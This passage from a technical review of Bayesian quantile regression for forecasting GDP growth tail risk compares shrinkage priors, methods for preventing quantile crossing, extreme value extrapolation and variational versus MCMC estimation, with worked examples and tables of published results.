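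| Implied prior for g | Ridge | Horseshoe, crisis last | Horseshoe, crisis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, calm quarter at 0 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Variance, crisis quarter | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between the calm quarters | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| Correlation, crisis and calm quarter at 0 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| Correlation, crisis and calm quarter at 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.195 |

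The squared exponential kernel assumes that g varies equally everywhere. Under the horseshoe, g is nearly flat in calm quarters but can vary in the crisis.

For the next crisis forecast, suppose the data alone put γ₁ at 0.5, γ₂ at 0 and γ₃ at −6, in percentage points and with standard errors of 1. The shrinkage in the earlier table turns γ₃ into −3.0 under ridge and −5.6 under the horseshoe. For a new quarter with the index at 2.8,

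g(2.8) ≈ 0.020γ₁ + 0.074γ₂ + 0.978γ₃,

so the 5% forecast lies 2.9 points below the linear part under ridge and 5.5 points below it under the horseshoe. With the index at 6, twice as high as in any past quarter, g is within 0.1 of zero under both. The choice of prior on γ therefore affects forecasts for a repeat of a known crisis and hardly affects those for a new kind.

If growth in the new quarter again falls six points below the line, the quantile score at τ = 0.05 is 2.9 for the ridge forecast and 0.5 for the horseshoe forecast. If growth lands on the line, the scores are 0.15 and 0.28. At this τ, forecasting a repeat that doesn't happen therefore raises the score by only 0.13 in a single quarter. These increases add up if the horseshoe also leaves the coefficients of many quarters that were unusual for harmless reasons largely unshrunk.

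These numbers treat the data as normal, and the contrast is sharper under the asymmetric Laplace likelihood. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.05, one outcome below the quantile adds at most 0.95 to the slope of the log-likelihood in γ₃. Under ridge with ω = 1, the penalty's slope reaches 0.95 at γ₃ = −0.95, and the mode stops there however bad the outcome was. The horseshoe's log-density flattens out, with a slope of only about 2/|γ₃| far from zero. Once the dip is deeper than about two points, the likelihood outweighs the prior until the dip reaches the observed growth rate. The posterior then has one peak there and another at no dip. With a horseshoe on γ, quantile regression therefore loses its usual protection against extreme outcomes in any quarter unlike the others.

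The dependence on order is slight in the example but can be larger. Suppose there are two crises, with the index at 3 and 3.2, and a quantile dips by two points only in the earlier one. If the earlier crisis comes first in Z, γ₁ must be −2 to create the dip and γ₂ must be 9.9 to cancel it in the later crisis. If the later crisis comes first, γ₁ must be 0 and γ₂ must be −10.1. The squared coefficients add up to 102 either way, so ridge penalizes both versions equally. The horseshoe penalizes the second version much less, because one of its two coefficients is exactly zero.

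When the quarters are in chronological order and there are many predictors, early crises affect later values of g more than late crises do. Suppose every pair of quarters has a kernel value of 0.61, the typical value under the median heuristic with 200 independent predictors. Lowering the coefficient of the 16th quarter, 1974Q4 in this sample, by ten then lowers g by 0.39 in every later quarter. Lowering the coefficient of the 152nd quarter, 2008Q4, by the same amount lowers later values of g by only 0.04. A forecaster could avoid this by replacing the Cholesky columns with the eigenvectors of K as basis functions, because the eigenvectors do not depend on the order of the quarters. But this would also remove most of the columns that single out one quarter.

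### Evidence from linear quantile models

Kohns and Szendrei tested the horseshoe on simulated data against three lasso-type methods. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso, and the adaptive lasso gives each coefficient its own penalty. In the sparse design, only six coefficients are nonzero, and they range from 0.2 to 1. In the dense design, every coefficient is at least 0.85. The table gives the root mean squared error of the quantile forecasts, with normal noise and 100 simulated data sets per cell.

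| Design | Training observations | τ | Horseshoe | Lasso | Elastic net | Adaptive lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 100 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| Sparse | 100 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| Sparse | 100 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.95 | 2.17 | 1.61 |
| Dense | 100 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 17.2 |
| Dense | 100 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| Dense | 400 | 0.1 | 1.54 | 1.32 | 1.18 | 1.21 |
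| Dense | 400 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.22 |

The horseshoe prior performs best in every sparse row, with its largest lead at τ = 0.9. In every dense row it performs worse than the elastic net, and with 400 observations it ranks last.

Part of the advantage at τ = 0.9 probably has little to do with selecting predictors. The noise is symmetric, so the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should be about equally hard to estimate, yet the lasso's error is more than twice as large at 0.9. The intercept is a likely reason. Its true value, 1 plus the quantile of the noise, is −0.28 at τ = 0.1 and 2.28 at τ = 0.9, so shrinking it towards zero does much more damage at τ = 0.9. Kohns and Szendrei note that the horseshoe shrinks the constant too much in dense designs. That matters for tails because the intercept sets how far the 5% quantile normally lies from the median.

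Their growth-at-risk application uses 229 US series that start by 1970, with an initial estimation sample of only 50 quarters. They measure the fit of each quantile with a pseudo-R², the proportion by which the forecasts reduce the check loss relative to a constant forecast.

| Horizon | τ | Horseshoe | Lasso | Elastic net | Adaptive lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.05 | 0.256 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.110 |
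| One quarter | 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| One quarter | 0.95 | 0.234 | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| One year | 0.05 | 0.296 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| One year | 0.95 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.088 |

The horseshoe has a large lead in the left tail at both horizons. However, the measure comes from a quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts, fitted afterwards, so forecasts that move with the true quantile can score well even if they are at the wrong level. A separate calibration test at the 10% level rejected the forecast distributions of every other prior at one or more horizons, but did not reject the horseshoe's at any.

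The competing methods in both exercises were all variants of the lasso. Carriero and colleagues compared the horseshoe with Minnesota priors and a frequentist ridge penalty in forecasts of US data from 1985 to 2019. They forecast GDP growth from small, medium and large sets of predictors, with 29 in the large set, counting lagged growth. They also forecast changes in unemployment and inflation from a few predictors each. The table shows quantile scores relative to an unpenalised quantile regression. For growth, that benchmark always uses only lagged growth and the financial index.

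| Forecast | τ | Horizon | Ridge penalty | Minnesota, fixed | Minnesota, estimated | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2 predictors | 0.05 | One quarter | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Growth, 29 predictors | 0.05 | One quarter | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Growth, 29 predictors | 0.05 | One year | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Growth, 29 predictors | 0.95 | One quarter | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
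| Growth, 29 predictors | 0.95 | One year | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Unemployment | 0.95 | One quarter | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment | 0.95 | One year | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Inflation | 0.95 | One quarter | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Inflation | 0.95 | One year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With two predictors, shrinkage does not improve forecasts of the left tail of growth. With 29 predictors, all three Bayesian priors improve right-tail forecasts by a statistically significant 17% to 29%, while their left-tail gains are smaller and not significant. The horseshoe has the best left-tail score of the three one quarter ahead, but across all the applications Carriero and colleagues concluded that no Bayesian method clearly beats the fixed Minnesota prior.

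The comparison is not quite even, because the Minnesota priors leave the intercept almost unrestricted, whereas the horseshoe shrinks it along with everything else. The ridge penalty's poor results in the left tail are also not evidence against ridge priors in general. Carriero and colleagues set the penalty's strength using past quantile scores, which in a tail depend on a few quarters. The estimated Minnesota prior is closer to Prüser and Huber's ridge prior than this penalty is.

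Those numbers come from the 2022 working paper, in which neither Bayesian nor frequentist shrinkage had a clear advantage. In the published version of *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2025) conclude that Bayesian quantile regression dominates. Marcellino (2025), in *An improved model to forecast tail risk to macro indicators*, adds that the gains from Bayesian shrinkage are relatively large and consistent in applications with more than a few predictors, and the two-predictor row fits this pattern.

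### Sparse or dense

The choice between ridge and the horseshoe for β depends on whether a few predictors account for most of the predictive power (a sparse model) or many contribute a little (a dense one). The usual reference for the dense view is a 2021 paper by Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, subtitled *The Illusion of Sparsity*. Prüser and Huber cite it as evidence that macroeconomic data are dense and interpret their own results the same way.

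Prüser and Huber compared the priors by averaging the logarithm of the prior variance over all coefficients. For the linear models at τ = 0.10, the averages lie between about −8 and −6, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.02 to 0.05. The lasso shrank the most and made almost every coefficient very small. The Dirichlet-Laplace prior also shrank heavily on average but left several coefficients sizeable, and it gave the worst forecasts. Prüser and Huber conclude that many small coefficients forecast better than many zeros and a few large ones. But the priors also differ in how much they shrink overall, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of having many small coefficients.

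The best left-tail forecasts in Carriero and colleagues' working paper support the same conclusion. They came from partial quantile regression, which compresses all the predictors into one factor, so every predictor can contribute. With 29 predictors, its relative scores at τ = 0.05 were 0.74 one quarter ahead and 0.70 one year ahead.

Kohns and Szendrei (2021), in *Decoupling Shrinkage and Selection for the Bayesian Quantile Regression*, report considerable sparsity that differs from quantile to quantile and that models of the average do not reveal. They estimate the model with a continuous prior, then set to zero the coefficients that contribute little to its fitted quantiles. Their growth-at-risk forecasts stayed as accurate after this second step. One of their priors is the spike-and-slab, which gives each coefficient either a narrow normal distribution around zero (the spike) or a wide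 one (the slab). They treat every number of slab coefficients as equally likely beforehand, as Giannone and co-authors recommend, so that the model can be sparse or dense depending on the data.

The two findings are compatible when predictors move together. Suppose two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.95. A sparse model gives one of them a coefficient of 1, and a dense model gives each 0.5. Their forecasts differ by half the gap between the predictors, which has a standard deviation of 0.16. The models are therefore hard to tell apart using data from ordinary quarters, and a selection step will keep one predictor whichever model is true. Prüser and Huber give the same explanation for why a selection method reduces their dense models' forecasts to a few variables. The choice of model matters in a quarter when the two predictors diverge. If one jumps by three standard deviations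 and the other doesn't move, the sparse forecast changes by three or not at all, depending on which predictor it uses, and the dense forecast changes by 1.5.

None of this shows which prior suits γ. Each entry of γ corresponds to a quarter, not a predictor, so a few crises with effects of their own would make γ sparse even if β were dense. Prüser and Huber shrank the nonlinear part more heavily than the linear part in almost every model. The horseshoe forecast less accurately than ridge in their linear models, but it was competitive one quarter ahead when the models included the Gaussian process. They always used the same type of prior for both parts, although the global-local form would also allow ridge on β with a horseshoe on γ.

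## Quantiles that cross, and quantiles beyond the data

A 5% forecast of −3 and a 10% forecast of −4 contradict each other, because growth can't be more likely to fall below −4 than below −3. GP-QR can produce such a pair because it fits each quantile level separately.

Even straight-line quantiles cross somewhere unless they are parallel. Suppose the fitted 5% quantile of growth is −1.5 − 1.2x, where x is the financial index, and the fitted 10% quantile is −0.8 − 0.8x. The gap between them, 0.7 + 0.4x, widens as conditions tighten and reaches zero at x = −1.75, where the lines cross. Linear quantiles that spread apart in a crisis, as those of US growth do, come together when conditions are very loose.

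Separately fitted linear quantiles are always in the right order when the predictors are at their sample means, so crossings happen in unusual quarters. For example, with 200 independent, normally distributed growth rates of variance 1 and one standardised predictor that has no effect on them, the true 5% and 10% quantiles are 0.36 apart. The fitted lines have about a 15% chance of being in the wrong order three standard deviations from the predictor's mean, according to the usual large-sample formula. With ten uncorrelated predictors, the chance is about 16% when each is one standard deviation from its mean.

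These chances depend mainly on how many outcomes should lie between the two quantiles, which is ten in this example, so they would be almost the same for the 50% and 55% quantiles. Tail quantiles are more likely to cross when forecasters choose closely spaced levels there, since only two of 200 outcomes should lie between the 1% and 2% quantiles. Flexible quantile functions are more likely to cross at all levels, because they rely on the few quarters that resemble the current one.

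GP-QR's quantiles can cross in a crisis quarter unlike any other. Suppose growth was −8 in that quarter, the linear parts of the 5% and 10% quantiles are −3 and −2, and λ is 1 at both levels. With a ridge prior of variance ω on the coefficient that acts as the crisis dummy, the posterior mode lowers the quantile by about ω(1 − τ). If ω is 0.25 in the 5% fit and 2 in the 10% fit, the quantiles fall by 0.24 and 1.80. The 5% forecast is then −3.24 and the 10% forecast is −3.80, and they cross only because the two fits shrink the coefficient by different amounts.

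Fitted quantiles often cross. Kohns and Szendrei (2025), in *Joint Quantile Shrinkage*, measured the share of fitted quantiles that would move if sorted. In simulations with 300 observations and four to ten predictors, the share was 67–75% for separate Bayesian regressions with flat priors and 34–61% with horseshoe priors.

### Repairing forecasts after the fit

The simplest remedy is to sort the forecasts, as Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon proposed in 2010. If the 5% forecast exceeds the 10% forecast by d, swapping them lowers the sum of their quantile scores by 0.05d, whatever growth turns out to be. Sorting therefore can't worsen an unweighted average of scores, although it can worsen the score at one of the levels. It changes only which level each value is assigned to, so it can't correct errors in the values themselves. In the crisis example, it gives −3.80 and −3.24, and the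 gap of 0.56 between them still comes from unequal shrinkage.

Rodrigues and Fan (2015), in *Regression Adjustment for Noncrossing Bayesian Quantile Regression*, use more of the information in the separate fits. An asymmetric Laplace likelihood fitted at level τ describes a whole distribution, so it implies a quantile at every other level s as well. If the fitted quantile is q, the implied quantile is

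q + (λ/(1 − τ)) · log(s/τ) for s below τ, and q − (λ/τ) · log((1 − s)/(1 − τ)) for s above τ.

In the crisis example, the 10% fit implies a 5% quantile of −4.57, and the 5% fit implies a 10% quantile of −2.16. Averaging each implied quantile with the direct estimate at the same level gives −3.9 at 5% and −3.0 at 10%, which are in the right order.

With many levels, a second Gaussian process sets the weights. Its input is the quantile level, not the predictors, and its length scale controls how far apart two levels can be and still affect each other's estimates. A very short length scale leaves each direct estimate unchanged. A very long one weights all the implied estimates equally. The results then cannot cross, because each fitted distribution has its quantiles in order and averaging preserves that order. Rodrigues and Fan proved that there is always a length scale that removes crossing.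 Santos and Kneib (2019), in *Noncrossing structured additive multiple-output Bayesian quantile regression models*, extended the method to several outcomes at once.

The weakness of this method is that the implied quantiles take their shape from the asymmetric Laplace density rather than from the data. That density is symmetric at τ = 0.5, so the median fit places the 5% and 95% quantiles at the same distance from the median, 4.6λ. Suppose the direct fits put the 5% quantile 6 points below the median and the 95% quantile 3 points above it. With λ = 1, averaging them equally with the median fit's implied quantiles gives distances of 5.3 and 3.8 points, which halves the difference between the two distances from 3 points to 1.5.

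Pfarrhofer (2021), in *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions*, limits smoothing by using the shortest length scale that prevents crossing. One version sets a separate length scale for each quarter. The other uses a single value throughout, which must be long enough to prevent crossing in the worst quarter and so smooths the others more than necessary.

Pfarrhofer's model has no predictors. It treats each quantile of inflation as a level that drifts over time, with a horseshoe-type prior on its changes and a time-varying λ. The benchmark is a model of average inflation with changing volatility. The table gives quantile scores relative to that benchmark, before and after the adjustment with a single length scale.

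| Inflation | τ | One quarter | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.05 | 1.07 → 1.06 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.74 → 0.73 |
| US | 0.95 | 1.28 → 1.26 | 1.05 → 1.05 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| UK | 0.05 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.14 → 1.14 |
| UK | 0.95 | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.19 → 1.18 | 1.16 → 1.14 |
| Euro area | 0.05 | 1.07 → 1.09 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| Euro area | 0.95 | 1.11 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.98 |

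The adjustment changes no score by more than 0.02, and Pfarrhofer concludes that it neither helps nor hurts much. Letting λ vary affected the scores far more. With a constant λ, the three-year scores at τ = 0.05 were 1.11 for the US, 1.39 for the UK and 1.15 for the euro area before adjustment. But a model with only a drifting level probably has milder crossings than GP-QR with 403 coefficients per quantile, so repairing them could matter more for GP-QR. Both sorting and the second Gaussian process can be applied to GP-QR forecasts without changing the model.

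### Estimating all levels together

A repair cannot recover information that the separate fits wasted. Joint models instead use the data at all levels to estimate each quantile.

With one predictor, two straight lines keep their order over an interval if they are in order at both ends. A linear quantile model that never crosses can therefore be written as

Q(τ | x) = (1 − s)·A(τ) + s·B(τ),

where s runs from 0 to 1 as x crosses its range, and A and B are increasing functions of τ. Tokdar and Kadane built a Bayesian model on this fact in 2012, with Gaussian-process priors behind A and B. Yang and Tokdar (2015), in *Joint Estimation of Quantile Planes over Arbitrary Predictor Spaces*, found an equivalent form for any number of predictors and any convex range. They report better accuracy and interval coverage than existing methods in their examples.

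These models also avoid the problem of choosing λ. A complete set of quantiles defines a probability density for growth, so the forecaster can use the actual likelihood of the data instead of the asymmetric Laplace likelihood. However, the model has to be right at every quantile level. If the quantiles near the median are curved in the predictors, forcing them to be straight can distort the 5% quantile too, which doesn't happen when each quantile is fitted separately. The Gaussian processes run across quantile levels, so they don't make the forecast nonlinear in the predictors.

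Kohns and Szendrei use the prior to penalise crossing. In their model, the coefficients at one quantile level equal those at the level below plus a change, and a horseshoe prior shrinks the changes towards zero. If all the changes are zero, the quantiles are parallel and differ only in their intercepts. The prior doesn't shrink the intercepts, so it doesn't pull the 5% quantile towards the median.

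In the simulations, this prior cut the share of out-of-order quantiles to 1.2% or less. Kohns and Szendrei also forecast euro-area industrial production and financial stress with monthly data from 1999 to 2018. The next table gives their left-weighted scores for industrial production, relative to separate regressions with flat priors. The constrained method, which Bondell, Reich and Wang proposed in 2010, minimises the total check loss over all levels and does not allow quantiles to cross.

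| Method | Quantiles out of order | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, flat prior | 23% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate, horseshoe | 17% | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Joint, crossing forbidden | None | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.803 |
| Joint, shrunken changes | 0.05% | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.803 |

Any kind of shrinkage provides much of the gain over flat priors. The joint prior lowered the left-weighted score by 6% to 9% compared with separate horseshoe regressions. Forbidding quantile crossing worked as well as discouraging it.

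Sharing information between quantile levels can also blur differences between the tail and the centre. To test this, Kohns and Szendrei simulated data in which four predictors matter only in the outer tenths of the distribution. Separate regressions sometimes estimated those coefficients with a smaller average error than the joint prior did. With a horseshoe prior, this was partly because the separate regressions shrank the true tail effects to zero, whereas the joint estimates were right on average but noisier.

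The euro-area results are harder to interpret. Separate regressions showed a sharp fall in the low quantiles of industrial production after a rise in financial stress, but no significant effect at the median. In the joint model, the fall varied more gradually across quantile levels, and the median also showed a lasting drop. We can't tell from the estimates alone whether pooling revealed a median effect that noise had hidden or pulled the median estimate towards the tail estimates.

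In *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk*, Huber, Poon and Zhu (2026) share information across 33 countries as well as across quantile levels. They rescale the predictors to lie between 0 and 1 and give all countries a common set of coefficients that never decrease with τ, so the common quantiles can't cross. Each country's coefficients deviate from the common ones according to a Gaussian process over quantile levels, and crossing becomes unlikely as these deviations shrink.

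Their proof bounds the chance that two of a country's quantiles cross by

p · exp(−m² / (4p²s²(1 − exp(−Δ/ℓ)))),

where p is the number of coefficients, m the smallest gap between the common quantiles, s the standard deviation of the country's deviations, Δ the distance between the levels and ℓ the length scale. The bound is loose. Their application has eight coefficients. With m = 0.36, s = 0.1, Δ = 0.05 and ℓ = 0.5, the formula gives 4.7, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To guarantee a chance below 5%, s would have to be about 0.03.

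The panel model's forecasts look much better on average than those from separate regressions for each country. For growth one quarter ahead from 2000 to 2023, its average loss relative to those regressions was 0.49 at τ = 0.01, 0.68 at 0.05 and 0.74 at 0.10. For the US, the relative losses were 0.32, 0.91 and 0.82. For Australia, the panel model doubled the loss at the 1% level. The separate regressions are easy to beat at the 1% level because their first forecasts use eight coefficients estimated from 82 quarters, in which fewer than one outcome should fall below the 1% quantile.

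Most of the improvement seems to come from the model's common factor, a quantity that moves growth in all countries at once, rather than from preventing crossing. Averaged over the levels from 1% to 10%, the full model's loss was 0.66 times that of the separate regressions and 0.70 times that of the same model without the factor. Without the factor, pooling and ordered quantiles reduced the loss by only about 5%, as far as one can infer from averages of ratios.

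The model makes a strong assumption that the factor shifts every quantile of growth by the same amount. If a global financial crisis lowers the 5% quantile by six points and the 95% quantile by one, the factor cannot represent the difference. The assumption therefore rules out, for common shocks, the asymmetry that made growth-at-risk popular. Huber and colleagues call it the most substantive restriction in their identification assumptions.

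A joint version of GP-QR would need a kernel that compares both predictors and quantile levels. With 203 quarters and 19 levels, g would have 3,857 values to estimate together. Kohns and Szendrei mention nonlinear models as a possible extension but do not build one.

### Below the worst quarters on record

Sharing information across levels doesn't help much at τ = 0.01, because the neighbouring levels have nearly as little data. In 200 quarters, only about two outcomes should fall below the 1% quantile. Without predictors, the worst growth rate in the sample minimizes the check loss at any τ below 1/200, so the 0.4% and 0.1% forecasts would be identical.

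Extreme value theory fills the gap with a result about shape. For a wide range of distributions, the shortfalls below a sufficiently low threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Papers on the subject shorten this to "GP", which has nothing to do with Gaussian processes. If growth falls below the threshold t with probability p, then for τ below p

Q(τ) ≈ t − (σ/ξ) · ((p/τ)^ξ − 1),

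where σ sets the size of the shortfalls and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, use this formula for the upper tail, and the version here is its mirror image. At ξ = 0 it becomes t − σ·log(p/τ). With a threshold of −1 at the 10% quantile and σ = 1.5, it gives the following quantiles.

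| Shape ξ | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −4.5 | −7.9 |
| 0.25 | −2.1 | −5.7 | −14.0 |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | −7.5 | −28.0 |

The shape parameter ξ barely affects the 5% quantile, but it does affect the 1% quantile and largely determines the 0.1% quantile. An estimate of ξ from k independent shortfalls has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 20 shortfalls and ξ = 0.25, that is 0.28, so the values of ξ in the table all lie within about one standard error.

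Slumps that last several quarters make the estimate less certain still. If a very bad quarter has a 30% chance of being followed by another, and there is no dependence beyond that, the standard error rises from 0.28 to 0.35. Carl and colleagues show that if a Bayesian analysis treats the shortfalls as independent, its intervals have the wrong coverage even in large samples. They correct the posterior with a variance estimate that allows for serial dependence. In their simulations, the corrected intervals were more accurate than both the uncorrected and the standard maximum-likelihood intervals. They also cover quantiles that depend on the past, in regressions where volatility changes over time.

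Growth-at-risk needs a tail that changes with financial conditions. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang let the tail's thickness vary through an exponent v(x) = exp(x′b), which corresponds to 1/ξ, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Their procedure for the left tail has three steps.

1. Take the growth rates below the sample's 10% quantile, c, and measure their distances from the median, M, relative to the distance of c from M. Estimate b from the logarithms of these ratios.
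2. Estimate F(x), the probability that growth falls below c given current conditions, from past quarters with similar predictors.
3. Compute the quantile as M − (M − c) · (F(x)/τ)^(1/v(x)).

Suppose M is 2.5, c is −0.5 and F(x) is 0.4 in a crisis. With an exponent of 4, the 1% forecast is −5.0. If the exponent falls to 2 in the crisis, the forecast is −16.5. The exponent also determines the expected shortfall, the average growth rate when growth falls below the quantile. With an exponent of v, the expected shortfall is v/(v − 1) times as far from the median as the quantile is, or 1.33 times as far for an exponent of 4 and twice as far for an exponent of 2. If the exponent is constant, the expected shortfall adds almost no information to the quantile.

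Adrian, Sasaki and Wang report that their method predicted more accurately than existing methods in simulations modelled on the data in *Vulnerable Growth*. In a long history of US growth, their forecast quantiles covered the outcomes about as often as they should. But a sample of 200 quarters provides only 20 growth rates for estimating b, and few past quarters resemble a crisis, which leaves little data for estimating F(x) in one. In large samples, uncertainty about F(x) dominates the forecast error.

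GP-QR could supply that missing piece. Its 10% forecast, q(x), is a threshold that growth undershoots with probability 0.10 by definition, so F(x) needs no separate estimate. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the shortfalls below q(x) would then extend the forecast:

Q(τ | x) ≈ q(x) − (σ/ξ) · ((0.10/τ)^ξ − 1).

Below the 10% level, quantiles from this formula can't cross, because the right-hand side always falls as τ falls. The Gaussian process would determine how the threshold varies with financial conditions, and extreme value theory would determine how fast the tail decays below it. Neither of the 2025 papers tests this combination. A constant σ would make the lower quantiles parallel to q(x), so a realistic version would let σ grow in a crisis.

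Extrapolation removes the check loss's protection against extreme outcomes. In the crisis example, with M = 2.5 and c = −0.5, if 20 tail quarters give a constant exponent of 4, the 1% forecast is −5.0. If the worst growth rate among them were −30 instead of −5, the exponent would drop to 3.1 and the forecast to −7.4. Whether to count the pandemic quarter as part of the ordinary tail is therefore a major decision.

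A 1% forecast for one country is hard to test against outcomes. If quarters are independent, there is a 29% chance that growth never falls below a correct forecast in a hold-out period of 122 quarters. Huber and colleagues' 33 countries provide 3,135 outcomes, of which about 31 should fall below a correct 1% forecast, but many of those would come from the same few global slumps.

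## The test on US GDP growth, 1991 to 2021

Prüser and Huber provide the most direct evidence on how GP-QR forecasts the tails of economic growth. They forecast US GDP growth with linear quantile regressions and three nonlinear versions, each under six shrinkage priors.

The predictors are about 200 series from FRED-QD, covering output, employment, consumption, orders, inventories, money, prices and financial markets. Prüser and Huber transformed each series to remove its trend. They also included the latest quarter's GDP growth and found that further lags made little difference. The sample begins in 1971Q1. They first fitted the models to data up to 1991Q1 and produced forecasts for 1991Q2 and 1992Q1, one and four quarters ahead. They then added a quarter of data, refitted every model and forecast again, until the outcomes reached 2021Q3. This produced 122 forecasts one quarter ahead and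 119 forecasts four quarters ahead, each at 19 quantile levels.

The nonlinear part g is a cubic polynomial, a spline or a Gaussian process. The splines need about 1,800 coefficients in all, compared with at most about 200 for the Gaussian process. The median heuristic sets the Gaussian process's length scale.

### Linear models come first

The benchmark is a linear quantile regression on the full data set with the fixed Minnesota prior that Carriero and colleagues recommended. The table gives the CRPS relative to this benchmark for the linear models that Prüser and Huber estimated by variational Bayes and for the two-predictor regression of Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone.

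| Linear model | One quarter, all levels | Left-weighted | Right-weighted | One year, all levels | Left-weighted | Right-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lasso | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Normal-gamma | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Horseshoe | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
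| Two predictors | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The sixth prior, a Minnesota prior with estimated strength, matches ridge in every cell.

One quarter ahead, the two-predictor regression scored the same as the benchmark, which uses about 200 predictors and a fixed Minnesota prior. The extra predictors therefore did not improve the forecasts overall under that prior, which according to Prüser and Huber shrinks the coefficients too little when there are this many predictors. With a ridge prior, the same large data set reduced the loss by 12%. The horseshoe, normal-gamma and Dirichlet-Laplace priors did no better than the two-predictor regression at either horizon.

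The two-predictor model is also weaker in the left tail than in the right one quarter ahead, although economists use it mainly to measure downturn risk. Ridge reduces the model's left-weighted score by 16%. At single quantile levels, Prüser and Huber found that ridge improved on the benchmark by up to 15–20% in the tails and by less at the median. Many of these differences are statistically significant.

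### How good is the variational approximation?

Every nonlinear result in the study relies on variational Bayes. Prüser and Huber approximate the posterior by three independent pieces: a normal distribution for all the coefficients, a distribution for the scale λ, and one for the random variables Vₜ that turn the asymmetric Laplace errors into normal ones. The normal distribution has covariance matrix

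(F′DF + B⁻¹)⁻¹,

where F puts the predictors and the basis functions side by side, B holds the prior variances, and D is a diagonal matrix with the expected precision of each quarter's error.

With about 1,000 coefficients, estimating one quantile takes under a minute by variational Bayes and over 15 minutes by MCMC. At those speeds, estimating 19 quantile levels in each of 122 quarters, for one model at one horizon, would take less than 39 hours by variational Bayes and about 24 days by MCMC.

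Prüser and Huber checked accuracy by estimating the linear models with both variational inference and MCMC. Each cell below gives the variational score followed by the MCMC score, both relative to the same benchmark.

| Prior | One quarter, all levels | One quarter, left-weighted | One quarter, right-weighted | One year, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
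| Minnesota, estimated | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
| Lasso | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Normal-gamma | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.07 / 1.01 |
| Horseshoe | 1.06 / 1.01 | 1.12 / 1.02 | 1.03 / 1.02 | 1.06 / 1.05 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace | 1.12 / 1.17 | 1.16 / 1.06 | 1.11 / 1.26 | 1.16 / 1.12 |

The paper concludes that the approximation does not reduce accuracy. That is fair for ridge one quarter ahead, and elsewhere the approximation is sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. But it makes the horseshoe's left-weighted score 10% worse, a larger difference than the Gaussian process's gain over linear ridge in any full-sample average.

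With the ridge prior at the one-year horizon, estimating the linear model by MCMC instead of variational Bayes lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.87. Adding a Gaussian process to the variational version lowers it to 0.86, so MCMC alone gives most of that improvement. The Gaussian process might gain from MCMC too, but Prüser and Huber compared the nonlinear models only under variational Bayes. GP-QR has at most about 400 coefficients, so checking a few of its quantiles with MCMC would have been computationally feasible.

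### What the nonlinear part adds

The next table changes the benchmark to the best linear model, the one with a ridge prior, which is harder to beat.

| Nonlinear part | Prior | One quarter, all levels | Left-weighted | Right-weighted | One year, all levels | Left-weighted | Right-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Ridge | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian process | Horseshoe | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
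| Gaussian process | Normal-gamma | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Gaussian process | Lasso | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | Dirichlet-Laplace | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
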